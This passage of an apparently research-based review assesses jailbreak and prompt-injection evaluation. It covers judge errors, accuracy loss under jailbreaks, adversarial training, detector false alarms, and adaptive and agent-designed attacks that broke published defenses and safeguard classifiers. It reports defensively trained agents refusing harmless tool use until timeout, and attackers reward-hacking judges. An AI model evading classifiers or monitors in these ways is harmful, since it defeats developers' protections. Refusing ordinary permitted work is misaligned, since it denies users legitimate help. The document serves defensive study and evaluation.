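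The same issue weakens Rahman and colleagues' estimate that about 95% of their reported successes are genuine. They put the chance of the judge wrongly reporting a severe violation at roughly 5%, but their calculation counts only one judgment per attack. An attack on one request can run to 24 replies (three tries of eight turns each), and it ends at the first severe verdict. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that never complied would be counted as jailbroken $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%, of the time. The errors surely aren't independent, and clear refusals should rarely trigger one, so the real figure is probably much lower, though still above 5% if the judge scores many replies.

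The judge's verdicts also guide this attack from turn to turn, so the attacker model can pursue a useless approach after a false alarm or abandon a good one after a missed success.

### When the attacker learns from the mistakes

Best-of-N finds judge errors only by chance, but an attacker that updates on the judge's score can learn to produce them. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in the harm it is meant to measure. The attacker's training rewards a high score equally whether it came from a real jailbreak or from a response that confused the judge.

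*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers some evidence of this. It included GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG that optimizes its added text on a judge's score as well as the usual loss. The researchers measured how well a different judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses by Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.64 on responses to ordinary GCG and 0.48 on responses to GCG-REINFORCE. This is what one would expect if optimizing an attack on a judge's score makes responses harder to judge, but the comparison covers only one judge and one target model, and the two attacks differ in other ways.

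The audit also tracked several attacks as they were optimized. Human ratings of harm stayed about level from early steps to late ones, and the judges' scores didn't consistently rise either. Optimization may still have made refusals less frequent, but the researchers labeled only flagged responses, so their data can't show whether it did. They suggest that these attacks work by weakening the model's tendency to refuse, and that once the model stops refusing, further optimization doesn't make its answers more harmful.

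Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that none of their successful attacks exploited a weakness in the scoring. The check matters because they ran large searches and trained an attacker on scores, and judge errors accumulate under those conditions. Their headline numbers therefore relied on human checking as well as automated scoring. An automated success rate without such a check is less certain evidence, especially when the attack had thousands of attempts or trained on the judge that graded it.

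### Harmful-looking answers can be wrong

A response may be useless even if people confirm that it complies with a harmful request. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Most judge models apply roughly the same standard.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark built in 2024, scores answers on specificity and convincingness as well as refusal. Its developers wanted to account for "empty jailbreaks", where the model doesn't refuse but gives an answer of little value. According to Nikolić and colleagues, they also found that jailbreaks made models' answers to questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, worse. But StrongREJECT still uses a language model to rate the harmful answers, and a convincing answer can be false.

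Nikolić and colleagues got around the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}},$$

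where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model and JailUtil is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it doesn't refuse.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B normally got about 94% of answers right. PAIR cut this to about 8%, a 91% reduction. Jailbreaks that left the question unchanged tended to reduce accuracy much less than those that rewrote it. How often a jailbreak got an answer was not clearly related to how good the answers were, so an attacker who picks the method with the highest ASR may get bad answers.

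Jailbreaks also made a commercial model less accurate when they bypassed its own safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics questions so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would treat them as harmful. PAIR and a related method got it to answer more than 99% of them, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. A judge that checked only for compliance would have counted nearly all of the attacks as successful, even when the answers were wrong.

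The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, seems to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced testers, on Anthropic's Claude models. On five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the more capable models did not lose less. The newer study covers a wider range of ability and includes many jailbreaks that encode the request, which weaker models often fail to decode.

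Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That seems sensible, although their figures may somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and reported the most accurate. Identifying the most accurate requires an answer key, which a malicious user doesn't have, though they could practice on harmless questions. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed more reasoning, and a preliminary test on an agentic task showed an average loss of 40%. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also very different from guiding someone through a complicated crime.

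The study includes a result on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that optimizes added text to get past a safeguard classifier and leaves the question unchanged. The attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts. With the attack applied, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 2% of its accuracy on the benchmark questions. Although the search never measured answer quality, in this case text that lowered the classifier's score further didn't make the answers worse.

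### What the signal is worth

A researcher testing a defense mostly needs to know whether the model complied with something its developer trained it to refuse. An inaccurate answer still counts against the defense, so the judge's verdict is close to what the researcher needs to measure. The judge's errors are manageable if someone labels a few hundred responses by hand. Those responses should come from the attack under test, since error rates measured on one attack may not apply to another. Even with the same judge, a comparison of two attacks is unfair if one produces more of the responses that judge gets wrong. Hand labeling takes days rather than seconds, but a study can do it once, after the search has finished.

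Checking for missed successes is as important as checking for false alarms. A developer using the judge that found no compliance in 900 responses would conclude that the model was safe, and would never discover the mistake by checking only flagged responses.

A malicious user needs only one good answer and doesn't care about the average, so they can tolerate a bad judge. In the example where 1% of responses are real successes, a user who reads responses at random has to read about 230 to have a 90% chance of seeing a real one. If the judge filters the responses first, the user has to read only about 33 flagged ones for the same chance, even though 93% of the responses it flags are not real successes.

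This only helps if the user can recognize a real success. Anyone can see whether a model has written the abusive message they asked for, and someone who asked for malicious code can try running it. With instructions for making a weapon, the people who most need the model's help are the least able to tell whether its answer is right, and testing it could be expensive, dangerous or likely to attract the police. An automated judge can't solve this problem. A more capable model partly can, because if its answers are usually right and a jailbreak barely degrades them, a user who can verify only that the model complied has less reason to doubt that the answer is correct.

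## Why must defensive training generalize, and how well does it?

A defender can train the model to refuse whatever a judge flagged, but the next attacker will probably send a different input. The training is useful only if the model also refuses attacks it has never seen.

### The defender's objective

The defender looks for model weights $\theta$ that solve roughly this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}(q)} \ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta; x, q)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\ell_{\text{refuse}}(\theta; b)\big].$$

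Here $q$ is a harmful request and $\mathcal{X}(q)$ is the set of all inputs someone might use to get it answered. The loss $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the model fulfills the request, and the maximum picks out the input on which the model does worst. The second term averages over harmless requests $b$, and $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$ is high when the model refuses one or answers it badly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much these failures count. If $\lambda$ is 0, a model that refuses everything minimizes the objective.

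The second term is an ordinary machine learning problem. A developer has plenty of harmless requests, can measure the average loss on a held-out sample, and can collect more requests if the estimate is too rough.

Nobody can compute the maximum in the first term. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ ways to write just 20 of them. The defender can only try some set $A$ of attacks, and

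$$\max_{x \in A} \ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta; x, q) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}(q)} \ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta; x, q).$$

The defender's estimate of the worst case can therefore be too low but never too high. The defender can calculate a margin of error for an average estimated from a random sample, but not for the worst case among inputs that attackers are still inventing.

Machine learning usually relies on test cases coming from the same source as the training cases, but a jailbreak attacker chooses test cases because the model fails on them.

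### Training on fixed attacks, or attacking during training

In the simplest form of adversarial training, the developer collects attacks that worked on an earlier model, pairs them with refusals and trains on the pairs. The set of attacks stays fixed as the model's weights change. Once the model refuses all of them, the loss on the set is near zero and further training teaches it little, even if a slightly reworded version of each attack would still work.

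The alternative is to search for new attacks inside the training loop:

1. Take the current weights $\theta_t$.
2. Search for an input $x_t$ that makes $\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t; x_t, q)$ as large as possible.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on $x_t$.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

Generating new attacks in each round of training comes much closer to the objective, because each round then uses an approximate worst case for the current model. Nasr and colleagues take the distinction between this method and training on a fixed set of attacks from research on image classifiers. There, only training with newly generated attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

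Searching for attacks during training takes a lot of compute. GCG needed 1.8 GPU-hours per request against Vicuna, so at that rate one pass over 1,000 requests would take 1,800 GPU-hours, and the attacks would start to become less effective as soon as the model's weights changed. More efficient attacks reduce the compute needed, and some developers now train an attacker and a defender together.

Attacks generated by optimization aren't necessarily varied. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran a pilot experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, to write prompt injections against the model, and added the successful ones to a set of standard training attacks. The attacker was rewarded only for success, so once it found a formulation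 that worked, it kept producing close variants, and its output became concentrated on two templates.

The trained model generalized, though not far. Its average ASR on unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but on one unseen family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search attack still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5% before training. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks with no attack present, 49.5% instead of 61.9%. He and colleagues present this as a failure to generalize, which seems a little harsh given the averages, but a defense that fails this often against an adaptive attacker provides little protection.

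Changing what the model learned to do brought a larger improvement. In a second version, the model had to reason before each action about whether that action followed from the user's task. The attack success rate dropped to 4.2% on unseen fixed attacks and 27.5% on adaptive attacks, and the model recovered some of its lost usefulness, completing 54.6% of ordinary tasks. The user's task is a good reference point because a prompt injector can't rewrite it. A model facing a jailbreak has no such reference point, because the user who sets the task is the attacker.

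### What theory predicts

There are theoretical reasons to expect defensive training to be hard. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that must stay correct when an adversary slightly alters the input. For a simple mathematical model of the data, they proved that training such a classifier can take far more examples than training one for unaltered inputs. A better training algorithm or a different type of model can't remove this gap, because it comes from how much information the examples contain. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

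A classifier trained on few examples picks up accidental patterns along with the real ones. On ordinary inputs, the accidental patterns push its output in random directions and mostly cancel out. An adversary can choose changes to an input that make them all push the wrong way. To resist such changes, the classifier needs enough data to get rid of patterns that would otherwise be harmless.

How many more examples robust learning needs than ordinary learning depends on the data. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, describes a later analysis of data drawn from overlapping bell curves, where an adversary can only shrink the signal relative to the noise. The analysis shows that robust learning needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning, which is a weaker result than showing that it needs many more. None of these theorems is about jailbreaks. They assume small changes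 to an input, whereas a jailbreaker may rewrite the whole prompt, so they are best read as a warning that success on ordinary data is little evidence of success against an adversary.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that screens prompts before they reach the model can work if it has less computing time than the model. A prompt could contain harmful instructions locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

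The proof constructs a particular model, and the paper concedes that this model may behave in contrived ways. It nevertheless concludes that filtering prompts without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. The theorem shows this for some models, which is less than showing it for the ones people use. The assumption behind it is realistic, though. Developers want filters to be cheap, and three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked were small classifiers guarding much larger models. (The fourth is proprietary.)

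### What false alarms cost

Filters also block some harmless requests, and even a small error rate adds up at high volume. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its filter has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. If the service also receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts that day and the filter catches 95%, it blocks 950. More than nine in ten of the blocked requests a reviewer sees are then harmless.

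False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because a filter may check every document and tool result they read. With a 0.1% false positive rate and 50 independent checks per task, about 4.9% of harmless tasks will set off at least one false alarm.

Research papers often test detectors at much higher false-alarm rates than this. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of four existing jailbreak detectors so that each flagged 5% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the imaginary service would wrongly block 500,000 requests a day. They set the thresholds using 200 harmless prompts, which is enough for a 5% rate but far too few to check a rate of 0.1%. A developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

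Errors can also be concentrated in certain kinds of prompts, which an average doesn't show. Detectors tend to flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as Zhang and colleagues' example of a request for help with a bomb-shaped cake. This most affects people who use such words in their ordinary work, like nurses, security engineers and crime novelists.

The four detectors look for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues attacked them with a white-box version of GCG that minimized a combined loss,

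$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}},$$

where the first part is the token-forcing loss and the second falls as the detector finds the input less suspicious. (This $\lambda$ only balances the attacker's two goals.) They then counted the attacks that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection, which is the ASR times the share of attacks that the detector missed. For one of the detectors, HiddenDetect, this came to 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Against this attacker, a 5% false positive rate had bought almost no protection.

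The test used small models from 2023, and most real attackers can't see a model's internal activity. The team's own detector still caught 85% of the attacks designed to evade it on Vicuna, at the same 5% false positive rate. So far, only its developers have reported this result.

### What defensive training costs agents

Defensive training can make a model less useful even without a filter. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, to models with and without training against prompt injection. Each agent had ten steps to finish a task. The table shows how often an agent's first step was a valid action and how often it finished before running out of steps.

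| Model | Defensive training | Valid first step | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, the agent has read only its instructions and the task, so it has seen nothing suspicious. StruQ models mostly failed by producing malformed actions, while SecAlign models refused to use their tools. Agent software typically treats a refusal as a temporary error and retries, and the model keeps refusing until the steps run out. In this way, SecAlign reduced the share of tasks Mistral finished from half to 1%.

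"Finished" seems to mean only that the agent stopped before the limit. The shares that finished and timed out always add up to 100%, with no separate category for agents that finished but got the task wrong. This may explain how StruQ on Llama 3 could fail at the first step 77% of the time and still finish 80% of tasks. The first-step figures are more reliable evidence of damage.

Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcut learning. If the attacks in the training data share surface features, such as certain words or formats, the model can learn to react to those features instead of to what makes an instruction illegitimate. It will then refuse harmless text that has the features and obey attacks that don't. They tested this with 289 attacks written to avoid obvious trigger words and 61 harmless technical texts that contained them. Before defensive training, Llama 3 8B refused 82.7% of the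 attacks and none of the harmless texts. After StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% (43) of the harmless texts. Some of the attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to the prompt injections StruQ was built to stop. That mismatch may explain part of the lost resistance, but it doesn't explain the refusals of harmless texts.

The table doesn't support the title's suggestion that every defense makes a model less useful. Meta SecAlign, a later method from Meta, reduced usefulness very little at either stage, although Li and Zhao compared it with a slightly older base model. Nasr and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version completed 73% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 57% for the Llama model that Meta had trained it from. Defensive training can evidently preserve usefulness, and a developer can check whether it has in an afternoon, because harmless tasks are easy to find.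 Checking whether it stops new attacks is much harder, and Meta SecAlign did badly against them.

### Twelve defenses, attacked a second time

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is named for the fact that attackers can study a defense after it is published or deployed. Most developers had instead tested their defenses against static sets of known attacks, or against general attack programs that weren't adapted to the defense. The team attacked twelve published defenses of four kinds, using one or more of gradient search, reinforcement learning, language-model search and human attackers on each. Only two of the twelve were tested against jailbreaks, and the other ten were tested against prompt injections.

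**Prompting defenses** add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. RPO, which optimizes a protective system prompt against known jailbreaks, is the defense that both gradient search and reinforcement learning broke. The team saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defenses and the kinds that worked without them.

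**Training defenses** fine-tune the model on attacks prepared in advance. The reinforcement learning attacker broke Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench requests. StruQ failed in every case tested, though the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. MetaSecAlign (the larger version of the previous table's Meta SecAlign) had an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% against the search attack. AI agents have since designed attacks on this model too.

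Filters pass or block the untrusted text. PIGuard held the search attack to a 71% success rate, while Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor did worse. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter couldn't have flagged them without also flagging many genuine notes.

**Secret-knowledge defenses** rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and treats the data as an attack if the model fails. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker evaded it and redirected the target model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since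 those must have come from the data. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with it.

The attack on Data Sentinel relied on a graded score that combined how likely the model was to produce the wanted output with how well the detector still repeated its key. The attacker's early attempts were simple, and nearly all failed. Partway through training, the attacker found a few that partly worked, and its score rose quickly as it refined them.

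The next table compares seven of the defenses on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each defense, it gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed, the ASR of a fixed attack template, and the ASR of the search attack, which had up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios.

| Defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
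| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard would have looked perfect if tested only against the fixed attack. Protect AI and PIGuard nearly halved the agent's usefulness, and PIGuard's relative success may come partly from how much it blocks. Successful searches took a median of 46 queries against PIGuard and 13 against the undefended model.

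The base model mattered as much as most of the defenses. Without a defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely but had an attack success rate of 75% under search. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as thoroughly as the other models, but they didn't test this, and their searches mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

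### People against search programs

The human attackers in the same study competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest with 40 challenges. They submitted one prompt injection at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Each challenge was beaten by at least one entrant.

The search program succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the human entrants, who together succeeded on all of them. The comparison favors the entrants, because many people made independent attempts at each scenario while the program had a single run of up to 800 queries. The program's results varied a lot between runs, so restarting it several times would probably have narrowed the gap.

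Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Effort varied between scenarios, so the percentages are imprecise. By late 2025, a search program was roughly as good as one committed, skilled person and worse than several hundred people of mixed ability. A defender who wants to know the worst case would have to test against both automated and human attacks.

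In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. Even at 0.4%, 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

### Other tests of adaptive attacks

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reached a similar result some months earlier with fewer kinds of attack. They tested eight defenses, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of incoming text and adversarial training, and adapted gradient attacks to each. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense. A trained detector that flagged 61% of the original injections caught only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

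Adversarial training had cut the success rate of the original attacks on an agent built on Vicuna from 56% to 12%. On the other agent, built on Llama 3 8B, the original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time even with no defense. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time there too, but this doesn't mean that the defenses made the agent weaker. The original attacks weren't optimized, and an optimized attack on the undefended agent would surely have done better than 9%. The study used 100 test cases, small models and an attacker with white-box access, and it didn't measure how much the defenses impaired normal use.

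He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses and an undefended model, taking the most successful attack in each case. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, but they may still be overstated because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that were selected for being vulnerable.

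### Has any newer defense held up?

The strongest evidence of progress comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed prompt injections had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and that by late 2026 attacks written by people in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which sixteen copies of a language model work in teams on the same scenario, share notes and successful ideas, and get a graded score. An attempt scores 0.4 for making the target call the right tool, and the rest for getting the details of the call right.

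Attackers had up to 320 attempts at each of the 100 scenarios. The figures below give the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
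| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon's 66% is far better than any result in the 2025 tests, and it was achieved without the separate filters that Google normally puts around its models. The improvement over 3.8 Flash suggests that developers can train models to have resistance that generalizes to new attacks. Google reported this result for its own model, although a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish a 34% failure rate. Nearly all the models from other developers, for which this was an outside test, did very poorly.

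The measured resistance depended heavily on the attacker. When the three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario, so a developer who tested with only those attackers would have measured perfect robustness. Resistance also depended on whether the attacker learned from earlier scenarios. In the main runs, the attacker used a fixed list of strategies prepared beforehand. In a side experiment against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it started with no list but recorded what worked and reused it in later scenarios, and resistance at 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%. The 66% came from the main runs, so it may overstate resistance to an attacker who learns from one victim to the next.

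The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading. The test therefore measures whether a model follows stray instructions, separately from whether it recognizes a dangerous act. Some models would probably resist better if the goal were obviously malicious. The test also covers only prompt injection.

RETA, a defense by He and colleagues, combines the reasoning step with more varied training attacks. They report an attack success rate below 10% for each of six adaptive attacks, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Those averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials, the number of trials that six attacks on 40 cases each would give. Even if an attack never succeeded in 40 cases, its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. The results include no attacks by outside teams, and several of the defenses that Nasr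 and colleagues broke had also looked excellent in their developers' tests.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker, run by a language model, that tried to extract secrets from a chat system over hundreds of rounds. Of nine defense configurations, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The defender knows the secrets in advance, so a program can search for them, but nobody has a comparable list of everything that counts as dangerous advice.

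### What an unsuccessful attack can prove

Sometimes a defense survives an adaptive test because the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents against prompt injection, tested its own models with an existing adaptive attack program. For most combinations of model and defense, the program's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", leaves the runs out of its results and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

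An attack that stalls for lack of a signal looks the same in the results as one stopped by a sound defense. A tester can try to tell them apart by running the same attack on an undefended copy of the model, using graded scores, or starting from attacks that almost work. Those checks catch a broken test, but they can't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

A successful attack on a defense is also limited evidence. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attack existed and gave little attention to the resources it would need. They don't claim that the broken defenses are worthless, and they recommend filters as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attackers. They also warn against ranking the twelve defenses by attack success rate, since the benchmarks and goals differed. They left out defenses in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted data, because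 attacks on them could not have succeeded in most of the study's scenarios.

Even when the attack is strong, judging only the final response can hide a defense's failures. Mia and colleagues tested defenses on two small recent models with nine jailbreak attacks and looked at agents' intermediate steps as well as their final responses. Some defenses filtered out the harmful final response after the agent's planning, memory or use of tools had already become unsafe. Mia and colleagues also argue that a defense should get credit only for what it adds to the model's own training, since a modern model may refuse most of a test set without the defense.

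## What happens when AI agents do the research on each side?

In the tests described so far, people designed the attacks and defenses, and programs ran them. AI agents can now do part of the design work. An agent reads about earlier methods, proposes a new one, writes the code, tests it, looks at the score and tries again. Researchers call this loop autoresearch. In 2026, separate teams used it to develop attacks and defenses, with broadly similar agents. The teams measured success in different ways, but their results are still more direct evidence about the argument over automation than a comparison of human-designed methods.

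### Agents that write attack algorithms

The agents in *Claudini* started with a library of 33 published attack methods, a script for scoring new ones and a fixed compute budget. They wrote white-box search programs like GCG, not jailbreaks. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, coded a new variant, ran it on a GPU and got back its average token-forcing loss on a few practice targets. The search used no judge model. The researchers then ran the programs on targets the agents had never seen.

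In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI, output a verdict that a harmful message was harmless. The agent practiced on a single harmful request. Each practice trial was limited to $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, which a data-center GPU could in theory perform in about a second. Real programs run far slower, but the agent probably still had its score within minutes.

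The researchers tested the resulting algorithms on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 19 of them (47.5%) past the classifier. The best algorithm from one agent run got 30 past it (75%), and the best from a second, independent run got 32 (80%). An attacker would still have to jailbreak the model behind the classifier.

The 80% success rate is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 40 requests to choose the best algorithm from each run of 100 iterations and to report its score. An algorithm with a true success rate of 70% would score 80% or better on 40 requests about one time in nine, and the researchers had many algorithms to choose from. But the lead over 47.5% is too large for this kind of luck to explain fully, and two runs that arrived at very different algorithms both achieved that lead.

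The other experiment removed harmful content from the task. The agent had to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, using 15 tokens of input. Tricks that depend on the target's meaning can't help with a random string, so a lower loss should come only from a better search algorithm. The agent ran 100 trials on three small open models, moving to the next model when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers tuned the 25 best earlier methods with Optuna, a standard program for adjusting settings, and ran 100 trials for each. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth trial and ended with a loss about ten times lower.

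The researchers then used these algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of carrying out a harmless instruction. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded on 100% of the 50 instructions, and the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. The 100% is not comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against the same defense, because they used black-box search on more realistic tasks, while this attacker could see the model's weights and only had to force one word.

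An earlier version of *Claudini*, from March 2026, reported a 40% attack success rate against the classifier, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, it reported 100%, compared with 56%. Both the baselines and the agents' algorithms have improved since then, and the agents' lead on Meta-SecAlign-70B has shrunk from 44 points to 18.

The gains also varied between models. The algorithm that reached 100% had a lower average loss over five models than any earlier method, tuned or not. On Llama 2 7B, however, its loss was higher than plain GCG's (4.49 against 4.15), although the agent had spent 44 of its 100 trials on that model.

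### Where the agents' ideas came from

The agents depended heavily on the library. With all 33 methods to build on, Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on random targets to 0.12. When the researchers gave it only GCG and internet access, it got no lower than 2.12, worse than the 1.41 from ordinary tuning of the best published method. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. In the restricted runs, Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

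Most of the agent's progress came from merging two or more published methods and then tuning the result. In the random-target run, one design led to 46 variants that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were about how to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect that their set-up is partly responsible, because the agent could only test complete attacks, whereas a person can try out part of an idea. They treat their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

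This reliance on earlier work is a small obstacle to attacking an open-weight language model, since dozens of attack methods are publicly available. It would matter more against a defense that only a new kind of attack could break.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to that case by asking agents to break defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written in the style of a homework exercise but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. In *Claudini*, every target offered the same loss through the same script, so the agent never had to figure out how an unfamiliar defense worked. The *AutoAdvExBench* figures date from March 2025, and today's coding agents would probably do better.

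### Attack research with only a yes or no

A research agent can also work without a loss. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the loop against two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each tested with three language models. The attacking system's only feedback was a yes-or-no verdict from each benchmark's own judge and a record of what the target had done. Each attempt could take up to ten minutes.

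The system wrote down why an attack should work before composing it, so that it could learn more from each verdict. It then checked the record to see whether the attack had succeeded or failed for that reason. It kept an explanation only after at least three confirmations, including at least one successful attack. Every ten rounds, a separate critic agent reviewed the collection for weak hypotheses and reward hacking.

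The researchers then froze the explanations and allowed one attack on each new test case. The attacks succeeded on 47.0% of test cases, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search method. That baseline was weak, because replaying the attacks published with the three benchmarks would have averaged about 37% over the same settings. On one benchmark, DTap, replaying did slightly better than the new system on both coding agents.

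Attack research can overfit too. Removing the critic barely changed the system's success rate during the search (72.5% instead of 74.0%) but lowered its success rate on new cases by 17.8 points. That drop matters to an attacker who wants a reusable method.

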